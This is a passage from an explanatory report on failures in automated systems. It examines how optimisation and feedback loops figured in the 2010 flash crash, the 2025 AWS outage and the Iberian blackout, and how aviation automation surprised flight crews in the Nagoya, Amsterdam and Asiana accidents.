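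How people and machines combine their answers also matters. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses for over 2,100 written cases. Groups that included both doctors and AI models were more accurate than groups of either alone, because the two made different errors that tended to cancel out. The researchers pooled separate diagnoses, so no doctor had to decide when to overrule a machine. A hospital can pool diagnoses when the decision can wait an hour, but a control room that gets two conflicting commands for one valve has to carry out one of them.

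## Whether optimisation was to blame in grids, markets and cloud services

Three failures have records detailed enough to check whether lost slack or an overreacting feedback loop caused them: the crash in American share prices on 6 May 2010, the outage of Amazon's cloud service AWS in October 2025, and the blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025. The relevant facts in each case are what people or programs were optimising, how the parts were connected, what the automation and the people did, and what ended the event.

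### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The E-Mini is a contract, traded electronically in Chicago, whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Investors use it to bet on the whole market or to insure shares they already own. More than 15,000 accounts traded it on 6 May 2010. News of the Greek debt crisis had unsettled the market, and by 2:30 p.m. in New York the standing orders to buy E-Minis had fallen to $2.65 billion, from nearly $6 billion early that morning.

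MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reprints an edited summary of a joint report by two American regulators, the SEC and the CFTC. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it held. It used an algorithm set to sell 9 per cent of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. For an earlier sale, the company had combined manual trading with algorithms that took account of price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell. This time it sold all 75,000 in about 20 minutes.

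Volume can be a misleading guide to how much a market can absorb. A busy market usually has many buyers, but volume also rises when traders pass the same contracts back and forth. High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, probably bought many of the first contracts. As a group they rarely hold more than 3,000 or 4,000, so they soon began to sell, often to one another. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, they traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings.

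A simplified calculation shows how this could drive the algorithm. Let $B$ be the number of contracts that other people trade each minute for their own reasons, and $S_t$ the number that the algorithm sells in minute $t$. Suppose that each of those contracts changes hands $n$ times before it reaches somebody who keeps it. Then

$$S_{t+1} = 0.09\,(B + n\,S_t)$$

The algorithm's sales settle at about 10 per cent of $B$ if each contract changes hands once, 16 per cent if it changes hands five times, and 90 per cent if it changes hands ten times. Above about 11 times, the sales keep growing until the algorithm has nothing left to sell. Nobody knows the value of $n$ for that afternoon, and the algorithm may not have met its target every minute, so the calculation illustrates the loop but does not reconstruct what happened.

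The E-Mini fell about 3 per cent in the four minutes from 2:41 p.m. and another 1.7 per cent in 15 seconds. Arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between markets, bought the falling contract and sold the matching shares, which pushed share prices down too. By 2:45:28 orders to buy E-Minis covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 per cent of the number at the start of the day.

### The exchange's pause and the firms' own pauses

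At that moment the exchange's software automatically stopped E-Mini trading for five seconds. IFM (2011), an American institute for financial education, explains that this function is meant to prevent a sharp move from triggering stop-loss orders, instructions to sell once the price drops to a given level. During the five seconds, selling pressure eased somewhat and more buyers came forward. The price steadied when trading resumed and soon began to rise.

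Individual shares went through a separate crisis at about the same time. Many of the firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell shares had built pauses into their systems so that staff could assess a sudden price move before trading again. Staff had good reason to be cautious, because the prices might have been errors, the exchanges might later cancel some trades and leave a firm with a lopsided position, or there might have been a catastrophe they hadn't heard about. Some firms offered worse prices or smaller amounts, and a significant number withdrew completely. Others traded by hand but could cover only a few shares, because volume had risen almost tenfold.

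Sell orders kept arriving when hardly any real buyers were left, so some were filled at "stub quotes", the absurd prices that firms post only because they are required to quote something. Some shares sold for a cent and others for $100,000. By about 3 p.m., staff had checked their data and systems, buyers and sellers had returned, and most prices were back to normal. The exchanges cancelled over 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 per cent away from those at 2:40 p.m.

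The exchange's pause stopped buyers and sellers together, whereas a firm that paused alone removed a buyer but left the sellers in the market. This is a practical reason to put one body in charge of a shared loop, as is the case of the five devices that were stable individually but unstable together. However, this was only one event, and the low price might have attracted buyers without any pause. People's careful decisions to withdraw also left shares without buyers that afternoon, though their later checks brought the buyers back.

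Regulators quickly introduced a five-minute trading pause for any large company's share whose price moved 10 per cent within five minutes, and later added moving limits on share prices. Under those limits, exchanges halted trading nearly 1,300 times on 24 August 2015. Many of the halts affected funds that hold baskets of shares, and traders struggled to value a fund when some of its shares had stopped trading. Halting one market while linked markets keep trading can therefore create a new problem.

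### The dispute over the official account

The regulators did not name the mutual fund company, but the press widely identified it as Waddell & Reed. CME, which runs the Chicago exchange, objected to the emphasis on the company's order. CME said the order made up less than 9 per cent of the volume while it was active and that the company sold more than half of the contracts as prices rose.

The regulators' figures support the objection about timing. The algorithm had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45 p.m., an average of 2,700 a minute. It sold the other 40,000 roughly two and a half times as fast, in about six minutes as the price recovered. Fast selling alone therefore did not push the price down once enough buyers had returned.

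CME's argument about volume is weaker, because it uses the same misleading measure as the algorithm. Much of the volume came from traders passing contracts among themselves. Among investors building up or reducing a lasting position, sellers sold over 80,000 contracts net between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m., while buyers took only about 50,000. The algorithm's 35,000 contracts were enough to account for the whole gap. But other sellers supplied more than half of these net sales, and everyone would have traded differently if prices had moved differently.

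Nanex, a market data firm, examined the company's trades and argued that its algorithm had offered contracts slightly above the market price and waited for buyers. Nanex blamed the damage on high-frequency traders who bought those contracts and then dumped them. This partly matches the regulators' account, which also described traders who bought from the algorithm and then sold aggressively.

In 2015 American authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader, with placing large sell orders that he meant to cancel, and said he had contributed to the crash. He pleaded guilty to fraud and to this practice, known as spoofing, in 2016, but his plea did not settle how much his orders had mattered. In *Crash Cart*, his statement as a CFTC commissioner, Chilton (2010) had already concluded that there was "no one culprit". That conclusion still seems right, although the algorithm's design is the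 easiest part to criticise.

### The AWS outage of October 2025

Computers find each other on the internet through the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names into numerical addresses. DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on, has one of these names in AWS's northern Virginia region. *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia Region* is AWS's own account of what went wrong with that name, and outsiders cannot check it against the logs.

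AWS maintains hundreds of thousands of DNS records for DynamoDB and similar services, and relies on automation to keep them current as machines fail or new ones become available. A program called the Planner regularly writes a plan that lists which machines should receive traffic and in what proportions. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, put these plans into effect. They work independently in separate groups of data centres, so that updates can continue if one copy fails. Shortly before midnight Pacific time on 19 October, they interfered with each other:

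1. One Enactor confirmed that its plan was newer than the plan in force, then ran into unusually long delays.
2. The Planner meanwhile wrote many newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied one of them.
3. The delayed Enactor, still relying on its earlier check, replaced the new plan for DynamoDB's main address with its old one.
4. The second Enactor ran a routine clean-up that deletes very old plans, and deleted the one that the first had just put into force.

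The deletion left the address record empty, so from 11:48 p.m. nothing could make a new connection to DynamoDB through that address. It also left the records in an inconsistent state that stopped every Enactor from applying another plan, so the automation could not repair the error it had caused. Engineers traced the problem to DNS within 50 minutes and manually restored the records by 2:25 a.m.

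Programmers call this a race condition, because the result depends on which process finishes first. As in a delayed control loop, the program acted on old information, but a single outdated check was enough to cause the failure and no oscillation was needed. The accident also depended on a safety measure, since AWS had installed three Enactors for reliability, and an Enactor working alone could not have had its plan deleted by another. Similarly, at Three Mile Island, which Perrow studied, a newly installed safety device was among the parts that failed.

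### Why the repair did not end the outage

The outage lasted another 12 hours, because losing the database had disrupted EC2, the service that rents out virtual computers. A program in EC2 has to check in with each physical server every few minutes to keep what AWS calls a lease on it. The checks need DynamoDB, so leases ran out across the region while the database was unreachable. Existing virtual computers kept running, but EC2 could not start new ones on a server without a lease.

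When the database came back, the program tried to renew a huge number of leases. This led to what AWS calls congestive collapse, in which the attempts took so long that they expired before the program could finish them, and every expired attempt added another to the queue.

Suppose 1,000 servers need a lease, the program has capacity for 100 leases a minute, and each attempt expires after five minutes. If the program works on all 1,000 at once, each lease takes ten minutes, so every attempt expires and the program starts again. If an engineer lets in only 400 servers at a time, the first batch is ready after four minutes and all 1,000 after ten. With the same capacity, the program finishes only if someone limits how many servers it handles at once.

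AWS's engineers had no established procedure for this. After trying several other measures, they limited incoming requests at 4:14 a.m. and restarted some of the machines that ran the program, which cleared their queues. All the leases were back by 5:28 a.m.

A backlog then built up in the program that registers newly started virtual computers with the network, and some of these computers went into service before the network could reach them. AWS's load balancers, which distribute traffic among computers, depend on regular health checks, and these began to fail on working equipment. A failed check took the equipment out of service, and the next successful one put it back. This switching overloaded the checking system, which then moved traffic away from whole groups of data centres, removing still more working capacity.

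At 9:36 a.m., engineers switched off that automatic failover. All the healthy equipment returned to service, and the connection errors stopped. They switched it back on at 2:09 p.m., once EC2 had recovered. They also disabled the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until they could correct the race condition.

Engineers noticed that the automation was responding to false readings and reduced the load so that the system could catch up, as resilience engineers hope people will do. To avoid relying on such improvisation again, AWS is adding a software limit on how quickly a load balancer can remove capacity during a failover, and a control that admits less work when the queue is long. It also intends to bring back the DNS automation, since nobody could keep so many records up to date by hand.

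### Reactive power and the voltage of a grid

The Spanish blackout began with a voltage problem, and a grid's voltage depends partly on reactive power. In a European grid, voltage and current go through 50 cycles a second. Coils and capacitors take in energy during one part of each cycle and give it back during another. Engineers call this exchange reactive power. It does no lasting work, such as heating a room, but equipment that absorbs it lowers the local voltage, and equipment that supplies it raises the voltage.

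A long power line supplies reactive power when it carries little current and absorbs it when it carries a lot, so a lightly loaded grid tends towards high voltage. Grid operators can lower the voltage by connecting shunt reactors, which are large coils. Power stations can also help stabilise it through an ordinary feedback loop, absorbing more reactive power as the voltage rises and less as it falls.

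Spain required that service from its nuclear, coal, hydroelectric and gas plants but not from wind and solar farms, which had to run at a fixed power factor. A plant run this way absorbs reactive power in a fixed proportion to the electricity it produces, whatever the voltage. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), by an American research institute, gives 0.98 as the lower end of the range. At that setting, a solar farm producing 100 megawatts (MW) absorbs about 20 megavars of reactive power. If it halves its output, it absorbs only about 10, even if the voltage is already too high.

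EPRI notes that nearly all grids with a large share of renewables gave up this practice ten to twenty years ago. Two Spanish utilities, Iberdrola and Endesa, paid for EPRI's review, and both have an interest in who is blamed.

### From a damped oscillation to a blackout

ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts from operators and regulators to investigate the blackout. Experts from two unaffected grid operators led the panel. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) summarises the panel's findings, and Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* goes through the full 472-page report.

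| Time on 28 April | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03–12:08 | Power and voltage oscillate, mainly in Spain and Portugal |
| 12:19–12:22 | A slower oscillation swings Iberia against the rest of the European grid |
| 12:32:00 | Voltage starts to rise, and large renewable plants cut output by about 500 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, taking 355 MW with it |
| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz disconnect, with a loss of 727 MW |
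| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in several provinces disconnect, with a loss of 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France disconnects |

Spanish and French operators responded to the oscillations by following an agreed protocol, reducing Spain's exports and reconnecting power lines inside the country. The panel found that this damped the oscillations but also raised the voltage, because more lines were connected and they carried less current. EPRI adds that operators cut exports by turning down renewable plants, which then absorbed less reactive power. *The Iberian Blackout* (2025), a technical analysis of the event, likewise finds that damping an oscillation can use up the margin against high voltage.

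The voltage was still within limits when the 500 MW reduction began at 12:32. At a power factor of 0.98, that reduction would have removed about 100 megavars of absorption, comparable to disconnecting a large shunt reactor. Small rooftop solar systems also seem to have switched off as the voltage rose, and the homes they supplied drew more power from the distribution grid.

Protective relays then began disconnecting plants to prevent damage from high voltage. But each of these plants had been absorbing reactive power, so disconnecting it pushed the voltage higher for the others. The three large disconnections removed about 2,000 MW in 21 seconds. Together with the earlier reductions, Spain lost more than 2,500 MW in about 78 seconds.

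Spanish rules left little or no gap between the highest voltage allowed on the main grid and the voltage at which plants could disconnect. The grid could reach 435 kilovolts (kV) at times, compared with 420 in Portugal, and plants had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440, depending on their age. EPRI found that the voltage in some places had risen by more than 15 kV in 30 seconds, fast enough to use up a 5 kV margin in ten seconds. Some plants had even less margin, because their owners had set relays to disconnect them below the required voltage or without the delay that would have let a brief peak pass.

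Automatic emergency plans also worked as designed, but they were not designed for high voltage. They disconnect customers when the grid's frequency falls because there is too little generation. Disconnecting customers does not lower a high voltage and can raise it further by reducing the load on the lines. EPRI suspects that disconnections raised the voltage in this way on 28 April.

More than 50 million people lost power. No person or device stopped the cascade, which ended only when the whole system had collapsed. Restoring the Spanish transmission grid took until about 4 a.m. the next day, and several regions' first attempts to restart on their own failed. *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures* (González, 2026) reports that the CNMC, Spain's energy regulator, later warned that operators had never fully tested the restoration process.

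### Prices that move many plants at once

The electricity market was optimising throughout. It selects the cheapest plants to meet demand, and their owners try to earn as much as they can from the resulting prices. On the morning of the blackout, growing solar output lowered prices and raised exports to 5,000 MW, according to Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout*.

When the price falls below zero, a plant has to pay to deliver electricity, so its owner has good reason to cut output immediately and restore it when the price recovers. EPRI observed renewable plants across Spain doing this that morning. In March 2025 Spain had also moved same-day trading from hourly to 15-minute intervals, so schedules could change more often. Spain had no general limit on how fast a plant could change its output. The panel found that some changes were as abrupt as those caused by an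 operator switching equipment.

This resembles the real-time pricing model of Roozbehani and colleagues, except that their unstable loop ran between price and demand. In Spain, the price mainly acted as a common signal that led many plants to cut their output at the same moment. The runaway loop ran through voltage and relays, and would have worked the same way if the plants had done so for any other reason.

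Price-driven changes in power output do not have to cause a blackout. On 1 April 2025, French output fell by about 9,000 MW in half an hour, mostly because solar and wind plants were reacting to prices, and the grid kept running. EPRI explains that where renewable plants help to control the voltage, such changes are mainly a problem of matching supply to demand.

The market also affected which plants were available to help. By 10 a.m. the schedule had taken 15 gas-fired units and several large hydroelectric units off the grid. Spain relied on these kinds of plant to control voltage.

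### What the operators could have done

Red Eléctrica, the company that runs the Spanish grid, can order a plant to run for safety reasons even if it is not among the cheapest. The day before the blackout, it chose two units for voltage control in the south-west. One of them became unavailable that night, and Red Eléctrica did not replace it. EPRI found that fewer large plants with voltage control were running on 28 April than on any other day recorded in 2025.

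EPRI also listened to recordings, supplied by Endesa, of calls between control rooms. Red Eléctrica's operators knew that the south was short of plants that could control voltage, and they mentioned the market's order of merit, which ranks plants by cost, as an obstacle to getting more. It is unclear from the recordings whether they thought they had the authority to ignore it. This looks like another case in which people failed to make a sacrifice judgement. The cost of starting an expensive plant was certain, and similar voltage problems in the preceding days had passed without a collapse.

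The utilities have put the point more strongly. In Bolsamania's *Las grandes eléctricas insisten en culpar a REE del apagón* (2026), the head of their association blames Red Eléctrica for running the grid with so few of these plants after repeated warnings. Red Eléctrica's *The SO presents its report* (2025) instead blames the generators. The company argues that it had planned on plants obeying the rules, that conventional plants did not absorb the reactive power they were required to, and that the first disconnection was improper.

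The panel assigned no liability, but its findings partly support each side. Several large conventional plants had missed their voltage-control targets, and the rules set no financial penalty for this. The panel also found that Red Eléctrica had resources it could not use in time. Operators had disconnected shunt reactors to raise the voltage when it dipped during the oscillations, and at 12:32 only about 58 per cent of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected. Operators switched the reactors by hand and could not decide on and carry out each switch quickly enough.

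EPRI counted more than 100 manual actions that affected the voltage that morning. Within one ten-minute period, operators disconnected 17 reactors and brought five power lines back into service. One reactor in the south changed state six times in three hours. The software that checks whether a grid is safe typically runs every 5 to 15 minutes, so operators who act this often are relying on an outdated assessment. The reactors did help to steady the voltage until 12:32, and it would be unfair to call the operators the source of the trouble, but their tools were too slow for a grid that was changing so quickly.

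### What the panel recommended

The panel wants grid operators to switch shunt reactors automatically. EPRI reports that France has already automated about half of its similar equipment, and that in Sweden in 2022, 35 devices switched themselves in quick succession during a seven-second fault and helped to prevent a collapse. EPRI warns that engineers have to size and distribute such devices carefully to avoid excessive switching. If every reactor in a region responded to the same reading at the same moment, they could push the voltage too far the other way.

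Other recommendations are that plants control voltage wherever possible, limit how abruptly they change their output and correct their relay settings, and that the Spanish grid stay between 380 and 420 kV. The panel also wants emergency plans that can respond to fast changes in voltage. ENTSO-E's statement on the report adds that market rules have to stay within the physical limits of the grid. The recommendations are voluntary.

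The speed of a reserve matters as much as its size. Spain had over 40 per cent of its reactor capacity in reserve at 12:32, but a reserve that takes minutes to connect can't help in a collapse that lasts 30 seconds. *The Race between Protection and Control* (2026) therefore uses the location and response time of the reserve to calculate how much reactive reserve a grid needs, so that the reserve can act before the relays do.

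Spain has begun to let wind and solar plants control voltage. By the end of October 2026, plants with a capacity of 15,000 MW had permission to do so, over 46 per cent of those that could, according to Acosta (2026), in *Red Eléctrica habilita ya 15 GW de renovables para dar un empujón*. Red Eléctrica has also proposed spending another 607 million euros on controlling voltage and oscillations. In response, the CNMC criticised the company for not carrying out investments it had already planned, as Monforte (2026) reports in *La CNMC critica la falta de ejecución de las inversiones planificadas*.

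### A verdict on each case

| | Flash crash | AWS outage | Iberian blackout |
|---|---|---|---|
| What was being optimised | Trading profits | Distribution of traffic among machines | Cost of generation and income of plants |
| What coupled the parts | Arbitrage and a shared pool of buyers | Dependence on one database | Voltage on a shared grid |
| What automation did | Sold according to volume, then paused the market | Emptied a record, then removed working equipment | Disconnected plants that were holding the voltage down |
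| What people did | Chose the algorithm, withdrew, came back | Repaired the record, limited work, switched off failover | Damped oscillations, switched reactors by hand |
| What ended it | A five-second pause and the return of buyers | Manual repair and a lighter load | Total collapse, then a staged restart |
| Was optimisation to blame? | Partly | No, though it may have spread the damage | Partly |

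The selling algorithm in the flash crash followed a rule rather than optimising, and whoever chose that rule left out the price. The high-frequency firms did optimise, and each kept its holdings small to limit its own risk, so together they could not absorb a large sale for long. Optimisation therefore helps to explain the market's limited capacity, but the sale was so fast because the rule was badly chosen. The earlier five-hour sale suggests that a slower program would have done much less harm, though that sale took place in a different market.

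The AWS outage started with a software fault that would have had the same effect whatever the plans were meant to achieve. If the delayed Enactor had checked its plan again just before applying it, the record would probably have survived. The pursuit of efficiency may have made the consequences worse, because AWS used one plan for the whole region to make capacity easier to manage and let many services depend on the same database. Nothing in AWS's account suggests that it had cut reserves to save money.

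The case against optimisation is strongest in Spain, where the market had removed part of the grid's reactive power margin by replacing conventional plants with cheaper ones. The panel's simulations show that a larger margin could have prevented the cascade, whereas more inertia, the steadying effect of heavy rotating machines, would not have. But optimisation does not explain why owners set their relays wrongly, or why an outdated rule still kept renewable plants from controlling voltage. *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), by the British energy research centre UKERC, points out that Red Eléctrica had already identified the gap in voltage control and was waiting for the regulator to approve a change. That change would have made the same market much less dangerous.

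After the blackout, Red Eléctrica ran more gas plants to keep the grid stable, in effect paying for a larger safety margin. In November 2026 the CNMC cut the company's incentive payment for 2025 by 84 per cent, partly because of the extra gas, according to Economía Digital's *La CNMC castiga a Red Eléctrica por disparar el uso de gas* (2026). Losing money for being cautious gives a grid operator a reason to be less cautious next time. However, the regulator has a duty to keep costs down, and renewable plants that control voltage should provide the same margin more cheaply.

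## Whether operators understand what the automation is doing

AWS's engineers took nearly 50 minutes to trace their outage to a faulty address record, and nobody was in danger while they looked. An airline crew close to the runway may have less than two minutes to work out why the aircraft is behaving strangely. Even when the automation is working as its designers intended, the crew can lose control because they misunderstand what it is doing. Researchers use the term "automation surprise" for cases where automation does something its operators did not expect, or fails to do something they expected. The best evidence comes from aviation, where psychologists have studied such surprises since the 1980s and flight recorders preserve what the crew and the automation did.

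### How a surprise forms

Pilots of a modern airliner steer mostly by instructing a flight management system, which stores the route and can fly nearly all of it. They can type a whole route on a keyboard, or turn knobs on a panel to set a single altitude, speed or heading. The current mode determines which of these instructions the system follows. *Autoflight Audit* (Rosenkrans, 2008) cites Boeing researchers who counted about 25 modes on a typical airliner.

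The system also changes modes by itself. Suppose the pilots have set a height of 10,000 feet. Shortly before the aircraft reaches it, the autopilot switches from climbing to capturing the altitude, so that it can level off smoothly. At 9,800 feet a controller asks for 9,000 instead, and a pilot turns the knob to 9,000. On some aircraft the new setting has no effect while the autopilot is in capture mode, and the aircraft keeps climbing without levelling off at either height. On an Airbus A320 of the early 1990s, turning the knob at that moment selected a mode called open descent, which idled the engines and lowered the nose to keep up speed, regardless of any height limits stored in the route. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, explain that this mode change contributed to the crash of an A320 at Bangalore in 1990. Ten seconds before impact, the crew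 discovered what had happened, but it was too late for the idling engines to regain power.

The psychologist Nadine Sarter and David Woods, a founder of resilience engineering, spent much of the 1990s studying such cases. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, find that surprises are most likely when three conditions coincide:

1. The automation acts without an immediately preceding instruction from the crew.
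2. The crew's mental model, their idea of how the system works, has a gap at that point.
3. The displays give only weak feedback about what the automation is doing and will do next.

Earl Wiener, who studied pilots of early computerised cockpits for NASA, reported that the three questions he heard most often there were what the automation was doing, why it had done that, and what it would do next. Sarter and Woods added a fourth, how the crew had got into that mode.

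The feedback is weak because the display names the current mode only by a short code, such as "V/S" for vertical speed, at the top of a busy screen. A green box appears briefly around a new code. According to the Boeing research that Rosenkrans cites, pilots still miss 30 to 40 per cent of the changes. If each of two pilots misses 30 per cent independently, both miss 9 per cent. Over an approach with ten mode changes, the chance that both miss at least one is

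$$1 - 0.91^{10} \approx 0.61$$

The true figure could be higher, because both pilots tend to be busy at the same moments. Most missed changes do no harm, since the crew expected them, but unexpected ones can. Rosenkrans also describes a simulator experiment, reported in 1995, in which researchers made the vertical mode change without a command from the pilot. The display showed each change normally, but 11 of the 12 pilots strayed significantly from their intended path.

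Woods and Sarter found that crews usually realise they have misunderstood the automation when the aircraft does something unexpected, such as flying past the point where it should have started to descend. The crew is then correcting the error after a long delay, when there may be little height or speed left to correct it with.

### Working the system without understanding it

In a survey by Wiener in the late 1980s, about 55 per cent of Boeing 757 pilots with more than a year on the aircraft agreed that its automation still surprised them, and about 20 per cent agreed that it had modes and features they did not understand. When Sarter and Woods put the same statements to Boeing 737-300 pilots at one airline, about two-thirds of respondents agreed with the first and 45 per cent with the second. Only 135 of the 887 pilots replied, and those who had been surprised by the automation may have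 been more likely to reply.

Sarter and Woods also asked for examples. Vertical navigation, the mode that calculates and flies the best profile for climbs and descents, produced the most complaints. In one case, controllers told a crew to cruise at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000, but the crew did not update the cruising height in the computer. The aircraft flew past the point where it should have begun to descend, and its speed fell from 280 knots to 190. When the pilots worked out the problem and started the descent themselves, the system descended at 6,000 feet a minute to regain its calculated path, setting off an alert at air traffic control.

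Another 54 reports arose because the airline's aircraft carried three slightly different versions of the software, which required different formats for the same entry, and because the "invalid entry" message did not specify which format to use.

Sarter and Woods watched ten crews learn to fly the 737-300 and found that pilots quickly mastered recipes for standard tasks but had more trouble with unusual ones, which required them to know how the modes affected one another. To test this, the researchers asked 20 pilots to fly a simulated one-hour trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had experience on the aircraft, about 1,000 hours on average, and six were finishing their training.

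Fewer than six of the 20 pilots had difficulty with any of the routine tasks. But when they had to explain, before take-off, how to abandon the take-off at 40 knots with the autothrottle on, 16 did not mention switching it off. Below 64 knots, the autothrottle drives the engines to take-off power, so if the pilot pulls the throttle levers back without switching it off, the levers move forward again. Of the four who did mention switching it off, one thought it was simply standard procedure and did not know the reason.

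A crew might need to leave the automatic approach mode immediately to avoid another aircraft. Three pilots could name all three ways to do this, and seven could name none. When the researchers cut off the radio signal that guides the descent, two indications disappeared from the display. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking straight at it. One participant said afterwards that they had been unaware of this gap in their knowledge.

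Sarter and Woods chose tasks that their earlier studies had shown to be difficult, so these figures do not measure how often crews get into trouble in service. The pilots also described the abandoned take-off without performing it, and a pilot who felt the levers move might hold them back. But the experiment shows that years of uneventful flying can leave large gaps in a pilot's knowledge that the pilot may be unaware of.

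Sarter and Woods later studied the A320, whose automation acts more independently. They collected pilots' accounts of being surprised by the automation, then ran a full simulation of flights. With older equipment, a pilot usually had to give a wrong command for something to go wrong, but when a system can carry out a long sequence of actions by itself, failing to step in can be enough. In *Team play with a powerful and independent agent*, Sarter and Woods (2000) conclude that losing track of the mode is "not simply a pilot problem".

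### Nagoya, 1994

On 26 April 1994, the first officer of a China Airlines Airbus A300 was manually flying an approach to Nagoya. According to Japanese accident investigators, he accidentally triggered the lever that selects go-around mode, which makes the aircraft abandon the landing and climb. The captain noticed and told him to cancel it, but the mode stayed on. The crew then engaged the autopilot, which began the go-around while the first officer pushed the control column forward to continue the descent.

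The control column moves the elevators, which are hinged panels along the back of the stabiliser, a much larger surface at the tail. Meanwhile, the autopilot was tilting the stabiliser to raise the nose. The effects of the elevators and stabiliser partly cancelled out, so the aircraft's path gave little sign of how far the stabiliser had moved. In about 20 seconds, the stabiliser moved almost to its nose-up limit.

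The crew disconnected the autopilot, but the stabiliser stayed where it was. As the aircraft slowed, a protective function added engine power, which pushed the nose up further. The captain took over and tried to climb away. The nose rose to more than 50 degrees, and the aircraft stalled and fell. Of the 271 people on board, 264 died.

The crew and the autopilot each formed a feedback loop around the same aircraft, with opposite targets. This combination could be lethal even if each loop was stable on its own. On many airliners, a firm push on the column disconnects the autopilot, but on this one it did not in go-around mode. The investigators listed three earlier incidents in which Airbus crews had opposed the autopilot in a similar way and survived. In 1993, Airbus had offered airlines a modification that would have let a firm push disconnect the autopilot, but had not made it mandatory,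 and China Airlines had not yet installed it.

The accident prompted the American aviation regulator, the FAA, to set up a team, which wrote *The Interfaces Between Flightcrews and Modern Flight Deck Systems* (1996). The team stressed that the problem was not confined to one manufacturer, airline or region. It found, as the journalist David Learmount reported, that pilots too often had a limited understanding of how their automation worked, and criticised ineffective training and the lack of regulatory guidance on cockpit design.

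Specialists from NASA and the European regulators also took part. The team made 51 recommendations, according to a British minister's answer in Hansard (1997). One was that regulators should check new cockpits for features likely to cause errors before approving them. The team acknowledged that economic pressure discourages safety changes that have no strong link to an accident, and warned that the weaknesses could cause more accidents if nobody acted soon.

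Some of the changes took a decade. According to Rosenkrans, the FAA amended its standard for autopilots in 2006, for the first time since 1964. Its guidance now recommends that the display draw attention to a new mode, for example by flashing for ten seconds. It also suggests a warning sound when an autopilot nears the limit of what it can correct, so that pilots can take over before it disconnects.

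### Two engines at idle

The next two accidents happened because crews thought the autothrottle was maintaining their airspeed. In the first, it had closed the throttles because of a false reading, and in the second, it had stopped controlling them.

On 25 February 2009, Turkish Airlines flight 1951, a Boeing 737-800, was approaching Amsterdam. At about 1,950 feet, the left of its two radio altimeters, which measure height above the ground, read minus 8 feet. The autothrottle was using that altimeter, so it closed the throttles as it would in the last moments of a landing. The autopilot was using the other altimeter, which worked, so it kept following the radio beam towards the runway, raising the nose to stay on it as the aircraft slowed.

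The crew had a good reason not to notice the problem at first. Air traffic control had brought them onto the beam from above, so they needed idle engines to lose height and speed. The display read "RETARD", the name of the landing mode, but with the engines idling, the aircraft seemed to be doing what they wanted. But the throttles stayed closed after the aircraft had slowed to the right speed.

The engines had idled for about 100 seconds when the control column shook at about 460 feet to warn of a stall. The first officer pushed the throttle levers forward, but the autothrottle was still on and pulled them back as the captain took control. By the time the captain had opened the throttles fully, the aircraft was too low to recover. Nine of the 135 people on board died.

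The Dutch Safety Board found that the altimeter had caused the same problem twice in the aircraft's previous eight flights. The crew's manuals did not explain that the autothrottle used the left altimeter even when the autopilot was using the right one. Boeing knew of similar faults and had judged that crews would have enough warning to step in. The Board also found that the crew should have abandoned the approach at 1,000 feet because it was not stabilised, but cockpit audits show that crews rarely abandon unstabilised approaches.

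On 6 July 2013, Asiana flight 214, a Boeing 777, was approaching San Francisco in clear weather. The beam that normally guides the descent was out of service, and the aircraft was too high. The pilot flying, an experienced captain who was new to the 777, selected a mode for changing height quickly. The crew had already set the target altitude to 3,000 feet in case they had to abandon the landing, so the aircraft started to climb. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the throttles back to idle.

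In that mode, pulling the throttles back puts the autothrottle into "hold", and it then leaves the levers where the pilot put them. The captain believed it would still keep the speed at the selected 137 knots. The speed fell to about 103 knots, nobody acted in time, and the tail hit the sea wall in front of the runway. Three of the 307 people on board died.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) gave the crew's handling and monitoring of the approach as the probable cause. It listed the complexity of the automation and Boeing's and Asiana's inadequate explanations of it as contributing factors. An FAA test pilot had questioned the same autothrottle behaviour on the Boeing 787 three years before the crash.

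### Accidents that go sour

Woods and Sarter call sequences like the one at Amsterdam "going sour" accidents. Something small goes wrong that the crew could easily deal with, but the crew and the automation together make the situation dangerous through a series of misunderstandings, omissions and ill-judged actions. The idea came from research by Woods, Richard Cook and a colleague on incidents in operating theatres.

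The sequence speeds up because a problem gives the crew more to monitor, discuss and decide. If the automation is awkward to instruct, they also have to spend time on its keyboard and menus. Wiener called equipment "clumsy" if it saves effort when the crew has little to do and demands more when they are busiest. At Amsterdam, because the aircraft turned late onto the beam, the crew were still working through their landing checks while the speed was falling.

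Woods and Sarter's test for such accidents is whether reviewers afterwards ask why nobody put the available information together. The test is weak in that almost any accident looks avoidable to someone who knows how it ended. It also doesn't show how many similar sequences of events ended well.

The pattern resembles Perrow's system accidents, but in his purest cases nobody could have understood in time how the failures were interacting. When a situation goes sour, the crew has many chances to stop it from becoming an accident, and Woods and Sarter think that crews' expertise usually does so. They suspected that such accidents made up a large share of aviation's remaining risk, but said that only future data would show whether the share was growing.

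### How often crews are surprised

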